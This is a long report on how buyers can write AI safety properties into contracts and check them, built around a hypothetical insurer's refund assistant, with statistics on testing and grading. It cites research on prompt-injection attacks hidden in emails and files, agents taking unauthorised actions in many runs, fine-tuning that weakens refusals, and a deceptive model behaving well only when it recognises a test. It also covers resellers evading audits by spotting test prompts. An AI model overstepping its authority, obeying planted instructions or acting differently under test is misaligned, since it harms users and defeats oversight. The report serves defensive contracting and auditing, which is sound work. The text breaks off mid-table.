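By January 2017, Post Office executives were noting in their minutes that they did "not hold the power" in negotiations with Fujitsu, which they thought saw the contract as a "cash cow". Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that the Post Office has repeatedly extended the contract since then and that Fujitsu may not leave until 2028.

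An AI buyer has one advantage, because it can store its own copy of every prompt and response. It still depends on the provider for records of which classifiers were running and when they changed, and standard terms give it no clear right to see those records.

### Small credits and old targets

Service levels can also fail because missing them costs the supplier too little. Suppose the insurer bought a finished assistant from a vendor for the same 2 million dollars a year, with a target of 99% correct refund decisions and a 10% credit in any month when the vendor missed it. The assistant makes 10,000 decisions a month, averaging $200 each. If only 95% are correct, and all the mistakes favour the customer, the insurer loses $100,000 that month. It gets back about $16,700, which is 10% of its monthly bill. The vendor has little financial reason to fix the problem if the fix would cost more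 than the credits it expects to pay, unless it fears losing the account. Even at exactly 99%, the insurer loses $20,000 a month and gets no credit.

An accuracy target can also go out of date quickly. A vendor might measure 99% accuracy before launch on a sample of ordinary requests. But once fraudsters find wording that works, they will keep using it, and the 99% figure will no longer be a good guide to the assistant's accuracy on the requests it is getting.

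The longer a contract runs, the more likely it is to go wrong in this way. Indiana and IBM assumed in their contract that there would be no serious economic downturn, but unemployment in the state then more than doubled. The State expanded IBM's work eleven times, and within three years it had replaced the centralised model with one that had more face-to-face contact. The contract had a procedure for changing its terms, but IBM never used it in response to the recession. An AI vendor has even less reason to renegotiate a target that a better model has made easy to meet.

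### The case for outsourcing terms

In 2026 several law firms argued that companies should buy AI agents much as they buy outsourced services. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) makes the fullest case, arguing that the usual AI terms, which leave the customer responsible for how it uses the product, are reasonable for a tool that drafts text for a person to check. It compares an agent that handles suppliers' payment queries by itself to business process outsourcing, in which an outside firm takes over a task and is responsible for how well it does the work.

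Mayer Brown proposes that the contract define the agent's tasks, its authority and when it must ask a person. For instance, the agent might be allowed to offer an engineer's visit but not a refund. The vendor would warrant that the agent stays within those limits and works to the professional standard expected of people. The vendor would also indemnify the customer against third-party claims when the agent breaches its limits, and keep logs of the agent's decisions for the customer to audit. Service levels would measure results, such as 99% of invoices processed correctly. In exchange, the indemnity might not cover harm from the customer's faulty data or from actions its staff approved.

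Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) suggests that the vendor could sell a finished service, delivered by agents, and remain responsible for its quality. A vendor that refused could still agree to targets for error rates and turnaround times. If those are hard to calculate, the parties could measure savings against the customer's past costs, though the firm concedes that this does not address accuracy.

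Some buyers are already asking for such terms. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated buyers want performance warranties and audit rights, that vendors are resisting some of these demands, and that more deals now include accuracy thresholds. Law firms are well placed to know what clients ask for because they negotiate these contracts, but none of these findings is evidence that the resulting contracts make agents work better.

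Indiana's experience is a reason for caution, because its contract already had most of these terms, including audits, a warranty clause, measured targets and payments for missing them. The terms did not produce a working welfare system, but they gave the State grounds to end the contract and eventually recover some of its money, which is more than most AI buyers could expect under standard terms.

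### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The comparison works best when a vendor sells a finished agent for a defined task whose results the customer can check, such as matching invoices to purchase orders. Agents can be easier to supervise than clerks, because ordinary software can enforce their limits and record every step. Mayer Brown limits its proposal to products of this kind, and contrasts them with general-purpose tools that customers use to build their own agents. The insurer built its own assistant on a general model, so the provider could fairly reply that it had never agreed to decide refunds.

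Even with a finished agent, the buyer has to choose metrics carefully. One of Mayer Brown's examples is a target that fewer than 1% of the agent's actions lead to consumer complaints. People who receive refunds they are not owed do not complain, so a vendor that adjusted the insurer's assistant to reduce complaints could easily make it more generous to fraudsters. This is the problem Holmström and Milgrom described.

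The comparison with IT outsourcing is weaker when it comes to control, because many customers share one model. An outsourcing firm can retrain or replace the team that serves one client, but a vendor that builds on someone else's foundation model usually cannot change the model. If a new version is easier to manipulate, the vendor may owe credits to all its customers at once. It probably cannot recover much of that from the provider, whose standard terms promise little about the model's behaviour. A warranty from a small vendor may therefore be worth less than it appears, though it still gives the vendor a reason to test new versions and choose its model carefully.

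Outsourcing contracts also often cover the supplier's key staff. The client may know who runs its account and be able to insist that they stay or ask for a replacement. Relational governance depends on such people sharing information and remembering past agreements. A company that buys a model through a cloud platform may never speak to anyone who worked on it.

Good work is also harder to define without human staff. An arbitrator has some idea of what a competent claims clerk would do, and Mayer Brown's warranty relies on that by treating the agent's work as if people had done it. But models make mistakes that few clerks would. An assistant might correctly explain a complicated policy exclusion, then refund a customer who claims to be testing the system. An arbitrator who asked instead what a competent model would have done would have no settled standard to apply.

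The deepest difference is in what the supplier knows. The theory of hidden information assumes that the supplier knows more than the buyer and could reveal it. IBM could find out how long its call centres kept people waiting, and Fujitsu held the records of its own bugs. But an AI model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody at the provider wrote the rule by which it decides whether a customer's story about a burst pipe is convincing. A duty to disclose would reveal what the provider has learned from its tests, but perhaps nobody knows how the model will respond to an untried trick.

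## Which safety properties can be written into a contract?

Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 technology service and development agreements signed since the start of 2023 and rarely found terms written for AI. The search covered only publicly filed agreements, so private ones may include them more often. Morgan Lewis notes that one such term, the accuracy threshold, takes a lot of time to write.

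Templates can also leave out the difficult part, which is deciding what the provider should promise. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) include an article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the commentary *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, this article leaves all the substance to two annexes, one blank and the other almost blank. A buyer can choose from five forms of clause to set out the provider's promises.

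### Five forms of safety clause

The simplest clause bans an outcome, such as "The assistant will never disclose one policyholder's personal data to another." To show a breach, the buyer needs to prove only one incident. A provider can comfortably sign such a clause if ordinary software prevents the outcome, as the insurer's payment tool does for refunds above its limit. If the outcome depends on the model, the provider would be promising something that perhaps no model has achieved. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to hijack AI agents with instructions hidden in the emails, files and web pages that the agents read. Some attacks succeeded against every one of the 13 models, which came from nine companies.

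A contract can allow some failures but cap their rate: "On the agreed test, the assistant will approve no more than 1% of invalid refund requests." The provider can run the test before signing and estimate what the promise is likely to cost. Insurers have begun to price such promises too. The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, reports that Mosaic Insurance and Munich Re offer up to €15 million of cover that pays when an AI system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance. Mosaic sets the target for each risk according to the model and the guarantee the insured company has given its customer.

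A buyer can also hold the provider to a document the provider has published, with a clause such as "The model will comply with every rule containing the word 'must' in the provider's behaviour specification of 18 December 2025." This saves drafting, and many of the rules in these specifications can be tested. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven public documents and asked a panel of AI models which ones an assistant could keep or break in a single response. The panel selected 68% of the obligations in the providers' specifications, compared with about 25% in conduct rules for financial firms.

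Current models do not keep these rules reliably. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, broke 31.7% of the hard constraints that Rhodes and Singer tested from OpenAI's own Model Spec. Two Anthropic models broke 22% and 23% of the same rules. Half of the test prompts put the model under adversarial pressure, and extracting the rules from the Spec sometimes dropped their qualifications, which makes the violation rates look worse. Even so, a provider that warranted strict conformity would probably be in breach from the first day. *SpecEval* (2025) also found a gap of nearly 20% between providers in how consistently their models followed their own guidelines. A workable conformity clause must therefore allow some rate of violations, which makes it a failure-rate clause with an existing list of rules.

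A process clause covers what the provider does: "The provider will run the agreed safety tests before each release, send the buyer the results within five working days, report serious incidents within 72 hours and keep a named safety engineer on the account." The provider controls whether it complies, and the buyer can often prove a breach by showing that the provider missed a deadline. But the provider could comply fully while the model got worse.

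Process clauses are also easy to write badly. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, distinguishes rules that a fixed check can settle, such as "logs are retained for twenty-four months", from rules that need a judge, such as "the disclosure is adequate". A duty to test "adequately" is the second kind. Rhodes asked four AI models to sort 832 rule conditions the same way. The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases but much less on regulatory text. On the rules for a working credit agent, all four tended to treat matters of judgement as checkable. A drafter who relied on a model to find the vague duties in a contract could easily miss some.

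Finally, a clause can fix the configuration: "The provider will serve the model version named in Schedule A, with the listed classifiers switched on at the listed settings." The provider is promising only its own conduct, so it doesn't have to predict what the model will do. The clause also makes the buyer's tests more useful, because the model in service matches the one the buyer tested. But the buyer has no remedy under this clause if that configuration turns out to be easy to fool.

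### The parts of a rate clause

A contract clause that limits an agent's failure rate has to specify the tasks used to measure it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 286 tasks and found that they did something the user had not authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar property and found that the more capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. The two studies used different models and tasks. Cao and colleagues put a tempting shortcut in every task and describe the result as a stress test, so it doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. If a contract promised unauthorised actions in fewer than 30% of runs without naming the tasks, the same agent might pass one benchmark and fail the other.

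The clause also has to define what counts as one case. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 0.5% of attack attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 of them would have a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but a limit on the success rate per attempt clearly protects the insurer less than the same limit per attacker.

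A provider that holds the test set can train its model on the questions, and a buyer that keeps them secret can make them unfairly hard. An independent tester avoids both problems if it keeps the set up to date. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software but held back nearly all the attack texts, giving the full set to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. They plan quarterly updates because fixed security tests soon go out of date.

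Whether a model meets a safety threshold can depend on who grades it. Rhodes and Singer scored stored answers with three AI graders from different companies. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, broke the hard constraints in OpenAI's specification in 22.5%, 35.0% or 42.5% of tests, depending on the grader. Under a clause with a 30% ceiling, the choice of grader would have determined whether OpenAI was in breach. The graders largely agreed on which models did better, so a buyer can rely on them more for choosing a model than for enforcing a threshold.

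Even a good grader can make a compliant provider appear to break a strict limit. Suppose the contract allows the assistant to wrongly approve at most 1% of invalid requests, and it actually approves 0.5%. If the grader mislabels 3% of cases in either direction, the measured rate is 0.5% × 97% + 99.5% × 3%, or about 3.5%. The AI grader that Zhang and colleagues used disagreed with a person on 3 runs out of 100. People can remove the false alarms by reviewing every failure the grader reports, but they also need to review a sample of the passes to look for failures it missed.

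A safety threshold should be a separate requirement in the contract, because a weighted score can let good results elsewhere make up for a safety failure. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a proposal for formal contracts with AI agents, counts a contract as fulfilled when Σ wᵢ·1[φᵢ] ≥ θ. Each φᵢ is a condition, 1[φᵢ] equals 1 if the agent meets it and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the condition's weight and θ is the pass mark. If politeness and speed each weigh 0.3, correct refunds weigh 0.4 and the pass mark is 0.6, a polite and fast assistant passes even if it gets every refund wrong.

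The remaining parts are the schedule and the exclusions. Shumaker's *The Artificial Intelligence Benchmark*, a law firm's guide to putting tests into contracts, recommends testing before deployment, after updates and when conditions change. Exclusions need as much attention as the threshold. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that use hidden instructions, reports that attacks placed in group chats succeeded against every model tested. A clause that covered emails and uploaded files but excluded chat messages would not cover these attacks.

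### How specifiable each property is

Some properties suit these clauses much better than others. The table ranks six of them by how easily an outsider could settle a disputed case. The ranking is a judgement, and the middle two could reasonably be swapped.

| Property, easiest first | What settles a disputed case | What the contract has to define |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions by agents | The log of the agent's actions | The forbidden actions |
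| Leaks of personal data | A search of the replies for known records | Who may see what, and whether hints count |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | The action log | The attacks, the channels and how often the attacks change |
| Harmful answers | A grader's judgement | The categories, with worked examples |
| Biased decisions | Statistics over many decisions | The measure of fairness and the groups |
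| Deception | Nothing a buyer can usually obtain | A narrower substitute |

Unauthorised actions are a good starting point for a contract because an agent acts by calling tools, and each call leaves a record. Zhang and colleagues give each task an "authorization contract" made up of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task and a list of actions outside the user's permission. For example, if a user asks which emails to delete, an agent that deletes some itself has overstepped, even if they were all junk. A commercial contract could use the same format, although it would cover only the listed actions. It should apply to ordinary use as well as attacks, because in matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

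A tester can check for leaks by planting fictitious policyholders in the insurer's database and searching the assistant's replies for their details. This is a fixed check, but it misses paraphrases, such as telling a customer that the neighbours have claimed twice for damp. The parties must also decide whether reading too much counts as a leak. Cao and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to draft a follow-up email and searches a manager's mailbox for useful material. The manager might reasonably object even if nothing reached an outsider.

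It is easy to check whether a model has resisted a hidden instruction, but hard to specify which attacks to test it against. In most of the competition's scenarios, a program could check whether the agent had taken the harmful action the attacker wanted. Attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. But the attackers could see much of the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so these rates are closer to an upper limit for a single turn than to a forecast. New attacks will also keep appearing after the parties sign the contract.

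Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes a grader's judgement, which is reliable when the request is flagrant. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used two AI models from different companies to judge whether chat models had complied with harmful requests, and the two agreed on 98.7% of the answers in the main experiments. The insurer's difficult cases are less obvious. A customer who asks how to describe water damage so that the policy covers it may want help with the form or with a fraud. Rhodes and Singer found that graders agreed less about weaker models, which they attribute to borderline answers. A contract can reduce the disagreement by attaching worked examples, though someone has to write them.

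To write a clause on bias, the parties must first agree on how to measure it. Suppose 10% of refund requests from one group of customers are invalid, and 20% of those from another. An assistant that made no mistakes would approve 90% of requests from the first group and 80% from the second, which would breach a clause requiring equal approval rates. It could comply by wrongly refusing one in nine valid requests from the first group. A clause requiring equal error rates would avoid this, but the insurer would need to know which requests were valid and which group each customer belonged to. Insurers may not have data on customers' groups, and some may not want it.

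Deception is the hardest to write into a contract because it depends on what the model registered as well as what it did. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that it has sent a refund when the payment has failed. It may have misread the payment system's response, or it may have registered the failure and reported success anyway. The transcript could look the same in both cases. A rate clause also relies on the model behaving the same way in tests as in service. A model that deceived people strategically might behave well whenever it recognised a test, in which case a low measured rate would be poor evidence of honesty.

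Examining a model's internal states might eventually help. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on these states and found that the probes could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones in models that had largely stopped refusing. But the researchers caution that a probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Training a probe for deception would also require agreed examples of a model lying rather than making a mistake, and customers of a hosted model can't access its internal states.

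A buyer can still contract for a narrower property: "Every message in which the assistant reports an action will match the action log." This would also matter in an attack. In the competition, an attack generally counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Competitors succeeded 8,648 times.

### What the deployer changes

When a model fails, the provider will ask what the buyer did to it. Vendors argue that a customer's inputs and use of the output can substantially shape the result, according to Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026). The evidence partly supports this argument.

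Zhang and colleagues ran the same models in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work step by step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5%, 14.0% and 18.9% of runs, depending on the harness. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often than those that did not (14.0% against 21.6%). This correlation may not be causal, since agents may ask more often in tasks that are easier to get right. But an insurer that told its assistant never to interrupt customers with questions might be removing a safeguard.

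Fine-tuning, which means further training on the buyer's own examples, can change more. Cao and colleagues' study of refusals covered 138 versions of eight chat models with published weights, each fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of the versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The effect depended on the training data. Light fine-tuning on 1,600 general instructions and answers weakened refusals in all 21 versions made from seven of the models, while maths problems weakened them in only one model. Harmful compliance also varied by chance, typically differing by 5 points and in one case by 26 when the researchers repeated the same training on the same data with a different random seed.

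These models were fairly small, and the researchers tested them without the classifiers that a provider runs around a hosted model, so the effect on a commercial service may be weaker. Still, a provider could reasonably refuse to extend its warranty to a fine-tuned model it had not tested. The buyer should test every fine-tuned version, even when the training data has stayed the same.

Changes to the prompt, tools and filter settings need a different rule. The insurer may edit its system prompt every week, so if any change voided the provider's promise, the insurer would soon have no protection. The parties could instead agree on a reference configuration and test whether each failure recurs on it. The provider would be responsible for failures that recur, and the insurer for those that appear only in its modified version. A buyer that turned a filter down would then bear the risk of that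 change, but an edit to a greeting would not release the provider from responsibility.

### Commitments that software can check

Alternatively, companies can write the contract so that software can enforce it while the agent works. Researchers have proposed several formats. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a "behavior contract" that lists the requests it covers, the conditions under which an agent may act, the acceptable outcomes, the operating limits and a procedure for grading what happened. Escalating a case to a person can count as an acceptable outcome. *AgentSLA* (2025) offers a formal language for service levels, but leaves linking it to automatic monitoring and enforcement for future work.

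*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further, with a system that blocks actions that would break the agreement. The parties write their constraints in a formal language. The agent runs inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, and can affect the outside world only through the tools there. With every tool call, it must submit a mathematical proof that the constraints will hold throughout the call, whatever the tool does within its described range of effects. A small program checks the proof, which is easy even if finding it took a lot of work, and the Airlock makes the call only if the proof is correct.

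In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros including fees, allows the agent to send a passport only to the consulate and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission. An email then tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the agent tries to do so. The Airlock rejects both calls because no valid proof exists for either, so it doesn't need to detect the bribe or the attack.

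The paper proves that the constraints hold at every moment for any agent, including a malicious one, if certain assumptions about the tools and the environment are true. This is attractive to a company that licenses a model, because the constraints don't depend on a promise from the provider and can be more complex than a fixed limit in a payment tool. The approach weakens confidentiality if the agent runs on a hosted model, because the provider receives whatever the agent sees. A clause limiting who may receive a policyholder's data would then have to list the provider.

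The proof concerns the system's records, and the parties care about the world. The authors connect the two with this condition:

ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⟹ Safe(w)

Here w is the state of the world and s is the recorded state. ρ(w, s) means that the record correctly describes the world, C(s) means that the record satisfies the contract, and Safe(w) is what the parties actually want. The condition can fail because the constraints omit something important. The record can also become inaccurate, for instance if a payment service charges a fee that it never reports. The proofs would still be correct, but the family would have overspent.

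The insurer's contract could require that every refund match a claim marked valid, go to the policyholder's own account and be paid only once. The Airlock could enforce these rules, but it could not establish that a pipe had burst. For such questions, the paper proposes that the parties appoint an "expert" when they sign, such as a particular model with a particular prompt, and that the contract treat its verdict as true. The paper acknowledges that someone could write a hotel description to win a good rating from the expert. A fraudster could similarly submit photographs of somebody else's kitchen, so the insurer would still need to know how often the expert is wrong.

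The paper suggests recording who is responsible for each remaining assumption, although a promise to take responsibility for a failure does not show that the assumption is true. It also does not yet measure whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough, or at an acceptable cost, to do useful work.

### A term for the insurer's refund agent

A full term for the insurer would combine several of the five forms. The provider of a general model would probably resist such a term, but a vendor selling a finished refund agent might accept it.

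1. **Configuration.** The provider will serve the model version in Schedule A, with the classifiers and settings listed there. The insurer will use the system prompt and refund tool in Schedule B. The tool will reject any refund above $500 or to an account other than the policyholder's.
2. **Limits.** In each test, the assistant will approve no more than 1% of invalid refund requests and refuse no more than 3% of valid ones.
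3. **Test set.** An independent tester will draw requests from the insurer's closed claims and remove the customers' names. The tester will add attempts to talk the assistant into a refund, and documents containing hidden instructions. It will keep the set secret from both parties and replace a quarter of it every three months.
4. **Grading.** An AI grader will compare each decision with the tester's answers. Two claims handlers, one chosen by each party, will review every reported failure and a random sample of the passes. The tester will decide any case on which they disagree.
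5. **Schedule.** The tester will run the test before launch, every three months, and within ten days of any change to Schedule A or B.
6. **Exclusions.** The provider is not responsible for failures that occur only after the insurer has fine-tuned the model or departed from Schedule B.
7. **Notice.** The provider will tell the insurer within 72 hours of learning about any trick that makes the assistant approve invalid requests.
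8. **Remedy.** If the assistant exceeds a limit, the provider will correct it within 30 days or refund that quarter's fees, and the insurer may then end the contract without penalty.

These terms limit wrong approvals and wrong refusals, but not how often the assistant passes requests to staff. The provider could include in Schedule A a classifier that refers every doubtful case to a person, and the assistant would pass its tests easily. If it referred 40% of 10,000 requests a month and each took a claims handler ten minutes, the insurer would need about 670 hours of staff time a month for work it had bought the assistant to do. A limit on referrals would prevent this, but the parties would have to negotiate a third number.

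The 1% limit also gives every test case equal weight, whereas fraudsters repeat whatever works. Suppose someone discovers that the assistant approves any claim that mentions a particular plumbing standard. The provider learns of the trick, reports it within 72 hours and does nothing else. The trick may appear once in the test set or not at all, so the assistant stays under the limit. If fraudsters use it 500 times before the next test, for an average of $200 each time, the insurer loses $100,000 and has no contractual claim against the provider. The insurer could add a duty to fix every reported trick within a week, but the contract would have to define "fix".

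## How can a buyer check what the model does?

The insurer's draft term for its refund agent allows at most 1% of invalid requests to get through. To enforce it, someone has to test the agent on enough invalid requests to distinguish a 1% error rate from a higher one, and grade the results correctly. The insurer also has to know that the model answering its customers is the one that passed the test.

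### How many tests a safety claim needs

If the assistant's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing all of n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% at about 3/p tests, so a tester who sees no failures in that many tests can be 95% confident that the true rate is below p. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 tests with no failures, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one test fails, the second figure rises to about 47,000.

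Rates that low are practical to check only when software can grade the answers. In the test for leaks with planted policyholders, a tester can send the assistant 30,000 questions overnight and have a program search the replies. If a claims handler needed ten minutes to grade each reply, grading them all would take 5,000 hours. Relying on live traffic would also take too long. If one request in twenty is invalid, the insurer's 10,000 decisions a month include only 500 invalid requests, so collecting 30,000 would take five years.

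Catching a provider that promised 1% and delivers 2% takes fewer tests. The usual formula is:

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the promised rate and p₁ the suspected one. The number 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly accusing a compliant provider to 5%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of catching a provider whose true rate is p₁. If p₀ is 1% and p₁ is 2%, n is about 800. A compliant assistant would fail about 8 of the 800, an assistant at 2% would fail about 16, and the insurer would treat 13 or more failures as a breach. Because failures come in whole numbers, the real chance of a false accusation is nearer 6%. Detecting smaller differences takes many more graded outputs, about 2,800 to tell 1% from 1.5%.

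### Checking every day

A 5% risk of false alarm applies to one test. If the insurer tested a fresh batch of outputs every day for 30 days, a compliant provider would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of failing at least once. If the insurer instead added each day's outputs to a running total and repeated the same test on the total, the chance of a false alarm would grow more slowly, but it would keep growing for as long as the insurer kept testing.

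Sequential tests limit the risk of a false alarm however often the insurer checks the results. In one simple version, the insurer keeps a score that starts at 1. Each failure doubles the score, because a failure is twice as likely at a 2% failure rate as at 1%. Each pass multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. The insurer declares a breach if the score reaches 20. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that a provider that keeps to 1% has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching that score.

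The test is also quick when the model fails often. At a true failure rate of 2%, the score reaches 20 after about 830 graded outputs on average, roughly as many as the one-off test requires. At 5%, it takes about 130.

A long run of compliant outputs, however, pushes the score close to zero. If an assistant became noncompliant in 2% of its outputs after 10,000 compliant ones, the score might take another 8,700 outputs to recover. The insurer should therefore restart the score regularly, say every quarter. Four restarts a year would bring the yearly risk of a false alarm to as much as 19%. Raising the threshold from 20 to 80 brings that risk back to 5%, but catching a 2% rate of noncompliance then takes about 1,200 outputs.

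All these figures are valid only if the cases are independent. Fifty refunds obtained with the same trick are closer to one failure than to fifty, so the contract should specify how to count them.

### Correcting for the grader

The last section showed how a grader that mislabels 3% of cases can turn a true failure rate of 0.5% into a measured 3.5%. In principle the insurer can reverse the distortion. If the grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly reports a share f of passes, then a measured rate q implies a true rate of:

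p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With q at 3.5%, f at 3% and s at 97%, this gives a failure rate of about 0.5%. But someone has to estimate f by checking the grader's work, and three mistakes in 100 checks are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. If f were really 1%, a measured 3.5% would mean the assistant was failing 2.6% of the time, well over the limit. Estimating f to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 hand-checked outputs.

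Having people review what the grader flags, as the draft term already requires, is usually cheaper. Out of 800 outputs from an assistant with a 2% failure rate, this grader would flag about 39, of which 15 or 16 would be real failures. Two claims handlers could review the flagged outputs in a day. The grader would miss perhaps one real failure, or more if it is less accurate on the difficult cases.

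### Is the promised model answering?

An intermediary that bills for an expensive model can save money by serving a cheaper one. To detect this, a buyer can compare distributions of outputs, a method that *Model Equality Testing* (2024) formalizes. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, measures how much the two sets of answers differ, then repeatedly shuffles answers between the sets to see how large a difference chance alone produces. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the service is probably running something else. The paper also provides a million sample answers from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions, so that others can try better tests.

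*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied such tests to resellers running "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It also used a fingerprinting tool, which matches a service's answers to those of known models. The equality tests covered eight model configurations from three resellers on four sets of questions. The models that one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both answered maths and science questions differently from the official models. According to the paper, passing such a test doesn't certify that a reseller is providing the model it claims to, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

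A swapped model is hard to distinguish from an honest change in settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested an audit that used samples of 80. The audit flagged 78% of cases where the service had replaced the model, and 8% of cases where it had kept the model but slightly changed the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. If one intermediary in twenty swapped models and the rest made only small temperature changes, about two-thirds of the flags would fall on honest firms. A flag is a reason to test again, but an arbitrator shouldn't accept a single one as proof.

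The same audit flagged 61% of cases where the service had changed only how much reasoning the model did before answering. Researchers looking for fraud would count those flags as errors, but an unannounced change in reasoning effort could itself breach a contract that fixes the configuration.

A reseller can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. If it answers a tenth of requests with a model that costs a fifth as much, it saves 8% of its costs, and only about eight answers in a sample of 80 come from the substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies this case and describes small shares of substitution as both hard to detect and economically relevant. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate the share of substituted answers as well as detect substitution. Its benchmark of 16 models from ten families pairs each claimed model with every other as the hidden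 substitute. Resellers could also recognise test prompts and use the claimed model only for those, an evasion described in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025).

Eighty answers of about 500 words each cost about $1.50 at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The insurer could afford to run the test every night on prompts that look like its ordinary traffic.

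The bigger limitation is that API-TAIL needs a trusted copy of the model's weights, so it suits Qwen and other models with published weights. For a closed model, the only reference is the provider's own service. The insurer can compare Claude on a cloud platform with Claude from Anthropic, but it can check Anthropic's service only against that service's earlier outputs. If it saves a large set of outputs on the day it accepts the system, a later comparison can show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether the change matters.

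A more sensitive version of the same idea uses the probabilities from which the model picks each token, which some services return. A buyer can send the same short prompt every hour and record the probability that the first token is, say, "yes". This probability varies slightly because the provider's hardware processes requests in different groups, so the buyer has to learn the normal range first. A change of weights or compression will often push it outside that range. Many services don't return these probabilities. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outsiders typically see only a fixed interface, and looks for evidence of substitution in the summaries that services provide of a model's reasoning.

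Attested hardware would give the strongest proof of which model the provider is running. Some processors can run software in a sealed area and produce a digital fingerprint of what they loaded, signed with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the contract listed the fingerprint of the weights and classifiers, the insurer's software could check the signed fingerprint against it before sending a customer's message, without seeing the weights. The provider would have to agree to run its service this way, and a matching fingerprint would still not show how well the model refuses refunds.

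### What the buyer cannot see

The insurer can't see the model's weights. It also can't see the models that the provider uses only internally, even though these may help to build the one it buys. And it usually won't hear when someone finds a new way to trick another customer's assistant.

Customers complain about refusals when a provider tightens a classifier, but ordinary customers notice nothing when one stops working. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap that it had not previously noticed in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks. An insurer could have run its full refund test every week during that gap and found nothing wrong.

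To detect a loosened filter, a buyer would have to send requests that the filter should block. The usage policies forbid some of these requests, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from bypassing its safety measures, so a buyer should get written permission for attack tests. Government buyers have sought an express right to run benchmarks.

### Cards, audit reports and certificates

Buyers usually start with the system card, which reports tests the provider chose. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI commissions outside work on early versions of its models, and says that for GPT-5 this covered deception and offensive hacking, among other risks (OpenAI). A buyer can treat a system card as a careful statement by an interested party. It covers the model only as it was at release.

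Outside testing before release can be limited. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and concluded that they were not hard enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. A buyer who read only "independently evaluated" in a sales document might not realize this.

The common American security audit report is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor tests only what the supplier includes in its description of the system. Auditors already check whether staff authorise and test software changes, so a large buyer could ask the provider to include its safety classifiers in that description. The next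 report would then contain evidence about changes to the classifiers, which the buyer can hardly get any other way, but it would not show whether the classifiers catch fraud.

Certification is weaker evidence of what the model does. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to have policies, assign responsibilities and assess risks. A certifier checks this management system, and a well-managed company can still sell a model that accepts every report of a burst pipe as true.

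### Evaluators inside the labs

In 2026 the leading labs began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

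| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
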